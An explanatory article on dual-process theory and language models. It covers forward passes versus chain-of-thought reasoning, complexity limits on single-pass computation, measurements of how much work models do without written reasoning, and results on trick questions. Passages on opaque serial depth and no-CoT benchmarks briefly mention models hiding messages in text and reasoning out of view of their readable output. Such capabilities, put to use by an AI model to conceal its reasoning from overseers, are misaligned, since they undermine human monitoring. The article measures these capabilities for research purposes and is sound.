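# Do Large Language Models Reason in Two Ways, Fast and Slow, and How Could We Measure It?

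## What the two types of thinking are, and what they could mean in a language model

Dual-process theory is the psychological view that humans have two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer immediately or after writing out some reasoning. Many AI researchers now use the psychologists' terms to describe that difference. Whether the description fits depends on the theory's specific claims. The theory is usually introduced with a small arithmetic problem.

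A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00 and the two together cost 2*b* + 1.00. Setting that equal to 1.10 gives *b* = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05.

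In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who introduced the problem, explained that the wrong answer is tempting because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, put the problem into a three-question test and found signs that 10 cents comes to mind first even in people who end up with the right answer. In the margins of the forms, people had often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of other people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did far better on a version with awkward numbers, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13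 cents more. No answer comes to mind immediately in that version, so people have to work it out (the bagel costs 12 cents). A wrong answer that a question is designed to make tempting, such as 10 cents, is called a lure.

### What makes a process Type 1 or Type 2

The popular names for the two kinds of thinking are System 1 and System 2. Keith Stanovich introduced them in 1999, Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* spread them in 2011, and most AI papers still use them, though Stanovich no longer does. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) argue that the names wrongly suggest the brain has exactly two systems, when "System 1" covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills. They use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead, and define each narrowly.

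A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears, without depending on higher-level control. It uses very little working memory, the small store in which a person keeps things in mind while working on them. Recognising a familiar face is an example. A Type 2 process needs working memory and makes possible what Evans and Stanovich call cognitive decoupling, which is keeping a supposition separate from what one believes in order to work out what would follow from it. For example, a person checking the bat-and-ball answer supposes that the ball costs 10 cents, works out what the bat must then cost, sees that the total is wrong, and drops the supposition.

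On this account, the other features usually listed are only correlates of the two types, not part of their definition. Type 1 processes tend to be fast, associative and unconscious, and they tend to produce the errors in experiments designed around a tempting wrong answer. Type 2 processes tend to be slow, serial and conscious, and more often give the textbook answer. Evans and Stanovich spend much of their paper on the problems caused by treating these tendencies as defining features. Someone can apply a rule through working memory quickly and carelessly, or carefully apply the wrong rule, and both are still Type 2 processes. They write that the most persistent fallacy in the field is to blame Type 1 processes for all bad thinking and credit Type 2 with all good thinking, when intuition is often right. A wrong or quick answer therefore doesn't show which type of process produced it.

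The answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, a standard example of an intuitive error, lacks some of the usual features of intuition. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* recounts a 2018 argument by the psychologists Melnikoff and Bargh that this first answer is both uncontrollable and intentional. It is uncontrollable in that nobody has found a manipulation that makes people think first of 8 cents or 13 cents, and intentional because it occurs only to somebody who is trying to solve the problem. Meyer and Frederick returned to the problem in 2023 with 59 studies and more than 73,000 participants. According to Byrd's summary in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, most people seem to reach 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and they are often aware of having done so.

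Evans and Stanovich favour a "default-interventionist" account of how the two types work together, in which Type 1 processes quickly supply a default answer that Type 2 reasoning may then replace. Most behaviour follows the default, and people intervene when a task is difficult or new and they care about the result. They seldom rethink a first answer they feel sure of, even on tasks where their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. In the main rival account, which Evans and Stanovich associate with the psychologist Steven Sloman, both types run side by side and any conflict is settled at the end. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would always have to wait for the slow one, and that working memory is too limited to use on every question. Their own account has critics too. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary printed alongside their paper, describes it as hard to distinguish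 from a single-process theory.

### Forward passes and written reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each step, called a forward pass, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers in a fixed order and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then uses those probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next pass. Within a single pass, nothing goes back to an earlier layer, and a standard model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. A model told to answer immediately gives a direct answer, which it has to reach in one pass or in the few passes it takes to write the answer out.

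The alternative is a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes and then reads before it answers. Once the model has written "2*b* = 0.10", every later pass can use that line. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) compares this to a person working through a sum on a notepad, with the text serving as an external short-term memory.

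Early models mostly had to be asked for such reasoning. Developers train reasoning models to produce it without being asked, usually through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, for example by leading to a correct final answer. Users can also set how much reasoning many current models do. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) describes settings that range from no reasoning to high.

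An adjustable thinking setting lets experimenters give the same model the same question with and without thinking. *ThinkJev* (2026) puts each question to the open model Qwen3.5 in two versions whose text is identical up to the point where the thinking would begin. In one version, the method immediately reads off the model's probability for each permitted answer. In the other, the model first writes a thought, and the method then reads off the probabilities for the same answers. Because the answer format is also the same, any difference between the two sets of probabilities comes from the thought and the few tokens of formatting around it.

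### Why researchers map one onto the other

A forward pass starts when text arrives and runs to its end, which resembles the autonomy of System 1 thinking. It also has nowhere to write down intermediate steps. Hagendorff and colleagues called the models of their day System 1 thinkers "on the surface" for this reason. Written reasoning is more like System 2. It provides space for those steps, takes longer, and lets a model try out an assumption and abandon it. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) likened plain token-by-token generation to System 1 and presented its own method, a search through alternative lines of reasoning, as the missing System 2.

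Later work applies the same labels to different kinds of model, or to different settings of one model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) treats models without built-in reasoning as approximations to System 1 and reasoning models as approximations to System 2. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses System 1 for answering at once and System 2 for working step by step, but notes that the model is predicting the next token in both cases. Halimeh and colleagues use a model's no-reasoning setting as a stand-in for System 1 and its high setting as a stand-in for System 2, and they confirmed that the high setting improved performance on a standard System 2 task. They call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that they compare inputs and outputs and make no claim about the process that connects them.

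The two types of thinking correspond least well to a language model's underlying mechanism. A model produces every token in a chain of thought with a forward pass through the same layers and learned weights that it uses for a direct answer. If one pass counts as Type 1, a chain of thought is a series of Type 1 steps. Hagendorff and colleagues accepted this. They saw nothing deliberate in how a model produces any single word, but thought the way the words build on each other resembled a System 2 process.

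Two other parts of the human theory do not apply well to language models. First, people rely on defaults because their working memory is small and in demand, but the models in these experiments do not face that scarcity. Second, the theory includes how people decide to stop and think, which depends on how hard the problem looks and how sure they feel. In a model, by contrast, Halimeh and colleagues note that the amount of reasoning depends largely on training and on a setting that someone else has chosen. An experimenter who switches reasoning on therefore learns little about whether the model would have chosen to reason on its own.

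Papers also use the labels differently. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained models on "System 1" and "System 2" answers of almost equal length, about 82 and 84 tokens. Their System 1 is a confident style of answer that relies on rules of thumb, and it isn't especially brief. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) draws the boundary differently again. It studied repetition priming, which is how one appearance of an item affects the way a model handles the next, in base models (trained only to continue text) and in models further trained to follow instructions. It reports that a distinction between automatic and controlled processing emerges with instruction training, without any prompt to think fast or slowly. If so, part of the distinction may exist within direct answers.

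Researchers also disagree over whether models have anything beyond Type 1. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) calls them System 1 machines by design, because they learn statistical associations and have no separate mechanism for handling symbols. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) argues that this kind of verdict is out of date, because reinforcement learning has produced models that deliberate at length without being told to. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about what the network is made of, which has changed little, while the second is about the deliberation it has learned to write out.

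### Four claims that can be tested apart

The claim that models think fast and slow is too broad to test all at once. It contains at least four narrower claims, and any one of them could be true of a given model while the others are false.

1. Direct answers follow familiar patterns. Asked for the price of the ball at once, a model gives whatever usually follows wording of that sort, whether or not it fits the numbers. This corresponds to the overlearned associations that Evans and Stanovich count among Type 1 processes. The familiar pattern may of course be the right one.

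2. Direct answers resist redirection, meaning an attempt to change them by an instruction, a new rule, advice or an edit, without retraining the model. This is the nearest thing to autonomy. People set a high bar here: in Byrd's summary of the 2023 studies, nearly half of the online participants stuck to 10 cents after being told outright that it was wrong.

3. Written reasoning overrides direct answers. This is the default-interventionist part, and it asks for more than a rise in accuracy. There has to be a first answer that the model leans towards, and the reasoning has to end somewhere else.

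4. Written reasoning can itself be steered. Evans and Stanovich reserve flexible goals and flexible control for Type 2, so a chain of thought that deserves the name should respond when someone changes its goal or its rules. Nothing guarantees that the steering improves the answer.

The claim that fast thinking resists instructions needs the most care when applied to a language model. In a person, we can picture an instruction reaching a higher level of control but not the process below it. A model processes the instruction and the question together, as one text in the same forward pass, so the direct answer can't come from a part of the model shielded from the instruction. Resistance can therefore only be a matter of how much a given instruction changes the answer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason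 to expect some resistance. It models people as if each had a language model in their head, and distinguishes habits stored in the weights from rules held in the current context. Leibo and colleagues argue that stored habits change through repetition and hardly at all through argument. They draw a parallel with language models, where changing the weights is a much more robust way to get a behaviour than asking for it in the prompt.

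An experiment by Halimeh and colleagues shows why override and steering need separate tests. They sent 3,600 simulated shoppers through an online grocery store, using six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller relative of each. With reasoning set to high, the agents were less swayed by a preselected default product than with reasoning off, but more swayed by information about what other shoppers chose. A single "robustness" score would have hidden these opposite effects by averaging them.

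### Three hypotheses about what lies behind them

Even if all four claims held for some model, it would still be unclear what kind of thing makes them true. The literature contains three answers.

- Two kinds of process: direct answers and written reasoning work in qualitatively different ways, so that some manipulations should change one and leave the other alone.
- One process repeated: there is only the forward pass, and reasoning is many passes strung together through the text they leave behind.
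- A continuum: answers differ in how much computation goes into them, and no boundary separates the fast ones from the slow.

Leibo and colleagues apply the one-process view to the bat-and-ball problem. When the problem is followed by the word "Answer", the most likely continuation is 10 cents. The same network can also generate a longer continuation that starts by proposing to go step by step, writes down the two equations and ends at 5 cents. On this view, the conflict people feel would be the network giving substantial probability to incompatible continuations at once, and deliberation would be a learned habit for getting out of that state. The idea did not start with AI, and *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* makes the same case about people, using Kahneman's example of 17 × 24. Nobody immediately sees that the answer is 408, but 10 × 24 = 240 comes more or less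 automatically, and the slow part is remembering the 240 while working out the rest.

Someone who believes in two types of thinking can accept nearly all of this. Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 by its use of working memory and by decoupling, not by the kind of steps it is made of, so a chain of automatic steps held together in memory could still count as a different type of process. Everyone agrees that a language model uses the same weights on every pass, so the dispute has to be about whether the behaviour of chained passes follows regularities that single passes lack, or just repeats the patterns found in single passes.

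The best-developed case for a continuum comes from an experiment on people, with a model used to explain the results. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) taught participants how neighbouring lights in a row of five depend on each other, then asked them to predict one light from any other. Half of the participants had five seconds per question. Their accuracy was lower at every distance, including between neighbours. The researchers had expected hurried people to fall to chance on lights that were not neighbours, as they would if they could not reason in steps at all. The results looked as if hurried people took all the steps but made more mistakes at each. If a single step goes wrong with probability *p*, an answer that takes *n* steps is right whenever the number of errors is even, because two errors cancel. The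 probability of a right answer is therefore (1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*n*)/2. When *p* is 0.1, accuracy falls from 90 percent for one step to 70 percent for four, and when *p* is 0.2, it falls from 80 to 56 percent.

The researchers then trained small eight-layer language models on the same task and took predictions from earlier layers, so that each step received less computation. Predictions from layer 4 resembled the results of hurried participants, and those from layer 6 resembled the results of unhurried ones. The task has no tempting wrong answer, so it could not have shown whether people fall back on intuitive answers under time pressure. Prystawski and Goodman add that their data might also fit careful reasoning that ran out of time.

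The evidence for language models of ordinary size comes from an experiment by Ziabari and colleagues. They took two 2023–24 models without built-in reasoning, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and trained versions of them to prefer the System 1 style, the System 2 style, or one of seven mixtures. The System 2 versions did better at arithmetic, the System 1 versions did better at common-sense questions, and accuracy changed steadily with the mixture in between. This steady change doesn't settle whether the two styles are distinct or lie on a continuum. If a model answered each question in one style or the other, and training changed only how often it used each, its average accuracy would change just as smoothly. Evans and Stanovich make a similar point about people, whose chance of overriding an intuition varies continuously with ability and temperament even if the two types of process are entirely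 distinct.

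## What a model can work out without writing anything down

Calling a direct answer "fast" suggests that it involves little work. How much work a model can do in one forward pass is partly a mathematical question, because the number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. Researchers have also tested this by giving models hard questions and making them answer immediately.

### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

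Imagine five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a list of instructions that each swap the cups in two positions. The task is to work out the final order. Suppose the first three instructions are to swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3. Someone with a pencil can write down the order after each swap, going from ABCDE to BACDE, then BECDA, then CEBDA. Each line is easy to write but depends on the line before it, so a list of *n* swaps takes *n* lines.

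A model that answers directly has only its layers to work with, and He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* why this limits it more than writing out its reasoning would. At each layer, the model's internal state for a token can use only what the layer below produced for that token and earlier ones, so information can pass through no more steps than there are layers. A longer list gives every layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. Each token the model writes adds steps by starting another pass through the layers.

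A model could also combine the swaps instead of taking them one at a time. Two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, so one round of work could merge the swaps in pairs, the next could merge those results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps then take three rounds, 128 take seven and 1,024 take ten. This is far fewer than one round per swap, but the number of rounds still grows with the list while the number of layers stays the same.

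Some versions of the puzzle have a better shortcut. With two cups, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so a model that can count the swaps doesn't have to track them. The five-cup version has no such shortcut if a standard assumption of complexity theory is right.

### The proofs and what they assume

The proofs treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. As He and colleagues recount, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a circuit of constant depth can reproduce any forward pass of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The circuit may have many gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.

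Tracking five cups belongs to a class of problems called NC¹, which can be solved by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Merging the swaps in pairs needs only that much depth. The problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, so if constant-depth circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in the class. Complexity theorists generally believe that they can't, but nobody had proved it when the transformer results appeared.

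*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) avoids that assumption by supposing that a model stores each number in a fixed number of bits. One pass can then solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, so they fail on long lists even with two cups.

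Li and colleagues also proved that with *T* written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that writing adds little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds a great deal with one step per item of input, which is what the cup puzzle needs. Both results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

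In September 2026, He and colleagues extended these limits to any transformer, regardless of its training. If someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a second copy of the question, the model's accuracy cannot exceed the best that a constant-depth circuit achieves on the task.

They tested this on a relative of the cup puzzle, in which each item in the list is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. On long enough lists, a constant-depth circuit can do no better than guess (again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ). Small four-layer transformers that had learned to write down the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased what these models had written, accuracy fell to chance. Models that wrote nothing down solved short lists but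 failed on longer ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists.

He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the MATH-500 and AIME mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about what a model can work out in one pass, because a model trained to reason at length may be worse at answering directly than its layers would allow.

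### How many steps real models have

The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, so we can't tell from them whether a particular model can follow 20 swaps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a more concrete idea by measuring the longest chain of simple operations in real models between one piece of readable text and the next. A simple operation is one like adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding up eight numbers in pairs takes three steps.

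When Google's open Gemma 3 models read the longest texts they accept, the count is at most 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. The smallest model's limit is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* for a text of *T* tokens, so doubling the text's length raises it by only eight steps. These are steps of arithmetic, and a single layer takes many of them, so the totals don't mean that the models can do thousands of steps of reasoning.

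Sheffield, Westover and colleagues use a similar count in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Across open-weight models, the count mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Redwood Research, the AI safety group where they work, gives a rule of thumb for a standard transformer: the number of layers times (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *T* + 17), where *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token internally. A 60-layer model with *d* = 8,192 and *T* = 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000.

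Developers can also add steps by looping, which means running the same layers more than once within a pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs each token through its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 (Raschka, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*). A model that loops a fixed number of times has more steps per pass, but the number of steps is still fixed.

OpenAI may have done something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* that part of the model uses looping. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company's chief scientist said the depth of its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, extra depth has at most doubled the number of available steps since 2023.

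### Questions that take people minutes

Direct answers have improved much more than that. Ward, Gould and Woodruff's 2026 study *Think Fast*, summarised in their *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026) on 43 benchmarks. The questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use and tasks such as hiding messages in text. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning first. The headline figures use only tasks with short answers, since a model that writes a long answer can work things out as it writes.

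The researchers graded each question by how long it takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. They had recorded times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. For each model they then fitted a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time and *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

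GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, and within individual subject areas the doubling time ranged from 246 to 387 days. The researchers also tried a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how long people take. They gave o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, eight attempts at each question and counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. By that measure, GPT-5.5 could directly answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubled every 437 days.

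An earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning found a doubling time of 182 days. According to Ward and colleagues, the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

It is clearer that the time horizon is growing than how fast. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days, and the one for GPT-5.5's own horizon runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons*, a reader pointed out that only one short-answer benchmark included questions that take people more than half an hour. The researchers replied that leaving out any single benchmark did not materially change their conclusions. When they used only questions with measured human times, the doubling time was 349 days, with an interval of 166 to 1,883 days. Some questions also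 test recall of facts, so part of the improvement may reflect greater factual knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra was too good for the test to measure well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the benchmarks, about 29,000 questions in all, and Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of those benchmarks. The fitted curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but it was nearly flat (*k* = 0.276), so predicted success rose from 50 to 80 percent only when questions became 150 times shorter, about a minute each.

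The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with questions of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that nobody knew Astra would score zero on such questions, and preferred to say only that the horizon was more than 8 minutes. The researchers' best guess, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, is 15 to 40 minutes, which is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Even the low end of the interval, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes that *Think Fast* had projected for 2028.

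No single horizon describes Astra well because its results vary so much between tasks. The last column of the table below gives the median estimate of its horizon on each benchmark.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 correct | GPT-6 Astra correct | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Coding | Turning English into shell commands | 77% | 85% | 13 minutes |
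| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Abstract reasoning | Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% | Too easy to estimate |
| Puzzles | Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Puzzles | Chess | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Puzzles | Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| Puzzles | KenKen (number grids) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Sudoku and KenKen often require a long chain of dependent steps, in which a player tries a number, follows the consequences and takes it back. That probably explains some of Astra's difficulty with them. But Astra had nearly as much trouble with crosswords, which depend less on such chains, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

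### Whether filler gives a model room to think

Filler tokens are meaningless text placed between a question and its answer. They give every layer more positions to work on, but they don't let the model do more steps in sequence. The experimenter chooses the text in advance, so it can't carry an intermediate result back to the first layer.

Filler text can still help, as Greenblatt found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…* with models released up to late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45 percent right, and 51 percent when each problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, dummy Latin, and giving it the problem five times worked about as well.

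The gain was larger on randomly generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, where counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 47 to 59 percent. This fits the proofs, because separate parts of a long expression can be worked out at the same time. But GPT-4.1 gained nothing on the arithmetic from filler or from repeating the problem. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53 to 68 percent when the problem was repeated, but dropped to 32 percent with filler.

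Repeating the problem helped Opus 4.5 as much as the filler did, which suggests that the filler was not simply a cue. In the filler prompt, Greenblatt told the model that the count was there "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". That sentence could have changed how the model responded even if the extra positions were of no use. The prompt for the repeated version contained no such sentence.

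Tests on GPT-6 Astra provide further evidence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the gain on competition mathematics rose from 2 percentage points with 10 filler numbers to 12 points with 500. Every prompt with filler included a sentence about it, so the presence of that sentence can't explain the rise. If the sentence also included the length of the count, as Greenblatt's did, the stated length might still have been a cue. This could be tested with a prompt that gives the length as 500 but contains only 10 numbers.

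In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) inserted filler, such as spaces, dots and dashes, into questions for open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model gained up to 12.4 points, and larger ones generally gained less. The best character differed between models, and too much filler hurt most of them. Filler also worked much better just before the word "Answer:" than after it, where a model was liable to continue the filler instead of answering. If filler only provided extra room for computation, the choice of character should make little difference. It probably does provide some room, but its effect also depends on how familiar the resulting text is to the model.

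### Combining several recalled facts

Some questions involve very little calculation but require finding several facts in order. One example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after?" A model has to recall the inventor, count the letters in the surname, and then find the element, and each step needs the result of the one before.

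Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, put this question to GPT-6 Astra and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and checked that neither used any reasoning tokens. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. Subramani then made the question longer by replacing a name with a description:

- With "the farthest-downstream national capital situated on the Danube" in place of Belgrade, Astra was right 70 percent of the time and Sol never.
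- With the Danube described as the longest river flowing through Ulm, Astra scored 62 percent and Sol 4 percent.
- With Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20 percent and Sol zero.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five linked steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, with 24 prompts, most of them tried 20 times on each model, and Subramani warns that some of the step counts may be off by one. A model might also skip a step, for example if Einstein and the Danube often appeared together in its training data, though Subramani thinks this unlikely for most of the questions.

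Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra's horizon on competition mathematics is many times longer, so the time a person needs is a poor guide to what the model can do in one pass. A person can recall a fact halfway through a chain of thought without special effort, but a model working in a single pass has to find the first fact early enough that the remaining layers can look up the next.

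Subramani suggests that looping may help here, because running the same layers a second time gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in the early ones. Looping would also carry forward the model's whole internal state, whereas written reasoning carries forward one token at a time. This would explain how a modest increase in depth could produce a large improvement, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation without knowing how Astra is built.

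### More steps or a different kind of process

These results suggest that a model answering directly can do more than repeat a familiar pattern. Opus 4.5 can't have memorised the answers to thousands of randomly generated sums, yet it got nearly half of them right when answering immediately. The bat-and-ball problem takes far less arithmetic than many of those sums. A current model that immediately answers 10 cents therefore probably made the mistake for some reason other than running out of steps.

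Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, uses complexity theory to argue instead that neural networks fundamentally match System 1 and symbolic systems match System 2. The proofs about transformers don't support a claim that strong. They limit what a network can do in one pass, but Li and colleagues showed that a transformer that writes down enough steps can solve any problem that a circuit of the same size can.

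In the cup puzzle, a model fails on a long list when it answers directly but succeeds when it can write. A single process with more or fewer steps would produce this pattern, so the puzzle doesn't show that models have two kinds of process. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the length at which direct answers failed depended on the number of layers, so one model may have to write out a list that a deeper model can track in a single pass.

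Someone who thinks models use two kinds of process could reply that no fixed number of layers is enough for every list. That is also consistent with a single process, because the proofs and time horizons show how much a model can compute with and without writing, but not whether it computes the same way in both cases.

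## Trick questions that invite a fast wrong answer

A current model can easily solve the bat-and-ball problem in one forward pass, so questions like it can test whether a tempting answer misleads the model. Researchers have tried hundreds of these questions on language models, and the results have changed a great deal from one generation to the next.

### How researchers score the answers

A count of wrong answers doesn't reveal much, because a model can get a trick question wrong without falling for the trick. Hagendorff and colleagues asked models when a cave would be half full if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills the cave after 60 days. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day. The tempting wrong answer is 30 days, half of 60. A small early version of GPT-3 answered "about 10 days". Nothing in the question makes 10 tempting, so the model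 probably just failed to understand it.

Hagendorff and colleagues sorted answers into correct answers, lures and everything else, because only the lures point to a hasty judgement. People also make mistakes unrelated to the lure. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave four newly assembled trick questions to more than 470 adults. Of the adults' answers, 36 percent were correct, 41 percent were the lure and 23 percent were other mistakes.

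Falling for a lure also means little if the model didn't know enough to avoid it. This matters most for semantic illusions, which are questions that contain a hidden false assumption. In one, the model is asked which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, but the church is in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", Hagendorff and colleagues reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as falling for the lure only if the model got the location right.

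Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, removed the phrase that makes the arithmetic questions tricky, "more than". GPT-3 then got every question of the bat-and-ball kind right. The change makes the questions easier, because if the bat simply costs $1.00, the ball really does cost 10 cents. The result suggests that GPT-3 had been answering this easier question even when given the original wording, much as people seem to when they subtract $1.00 from $1.10.

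### How lure answers rose and then fell

The main study by Hagendorff and colleagues, from 2023, used 150 new questions modelled on Frederick's three-question test, 50 for each original question. One set followed the bat-and-ball problem and another the doubling problem. The third set had questions like this one: if 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4 jackets? The correct answer is 7 hours, and the tempting wrong answer is 4. The researchers added 50 semantic illusions and gave all 200 questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They also recruited 500 people online, who each answered one question of each kind, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help.

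A model apparently has to interpret a trick question fairly well before it gives the tempting wrong answer. The earliest models gave that answer to fewer than 5 percent of the arithmetic questions, because most of their answers made little sense. The few questions they got right were mostly jacket-type questions, which a model can solve by repeating the number that appears most often. The rate of tempting wrong answers rose to 21 percent in a mid-sized GPT-3 model and to between 70 and 90 percent in the largest ones, compared with 55 percent for people.

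Later models almost never gave the fast wrong answers that the questions invite. The table shows the results for the arithmetic questions, starting with GPT-3-davinci-003, the last of the large GPT-3 models in the study.

| Who answered | Correct | Lure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
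| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Written reasoning accounts for some of the change. GPT-3 usually gave only an answer, while 97 percent of ChatGPT-3.5's replies and 85 percent of ChatGPT-4's included some reasoning. When the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra, it gave the tempting wrong answer far less often, but most of its attempts at algebra went wrong.

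But ChatGPT-4 did nearly as well when told to give the shortest possible answer and not to explain, getting 88 percent right. The same instruction did not significantly change ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy. Results on the semantic illusions were similar. GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption in 72 percent of them and people missed it in 64 percent, while ChatGPT-4 spotted it in 88 percent.

Another team found much the same progression with its own versions of the reflection test, as reported in *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* Older models gave no sensible answers, intermediate ones tended to give the tempting wrong answer, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 outperformed people. The questions people found hardest were not always the hardest for the models. When the team retested ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few months later, the models' scores had changed, sometimes for the worse.

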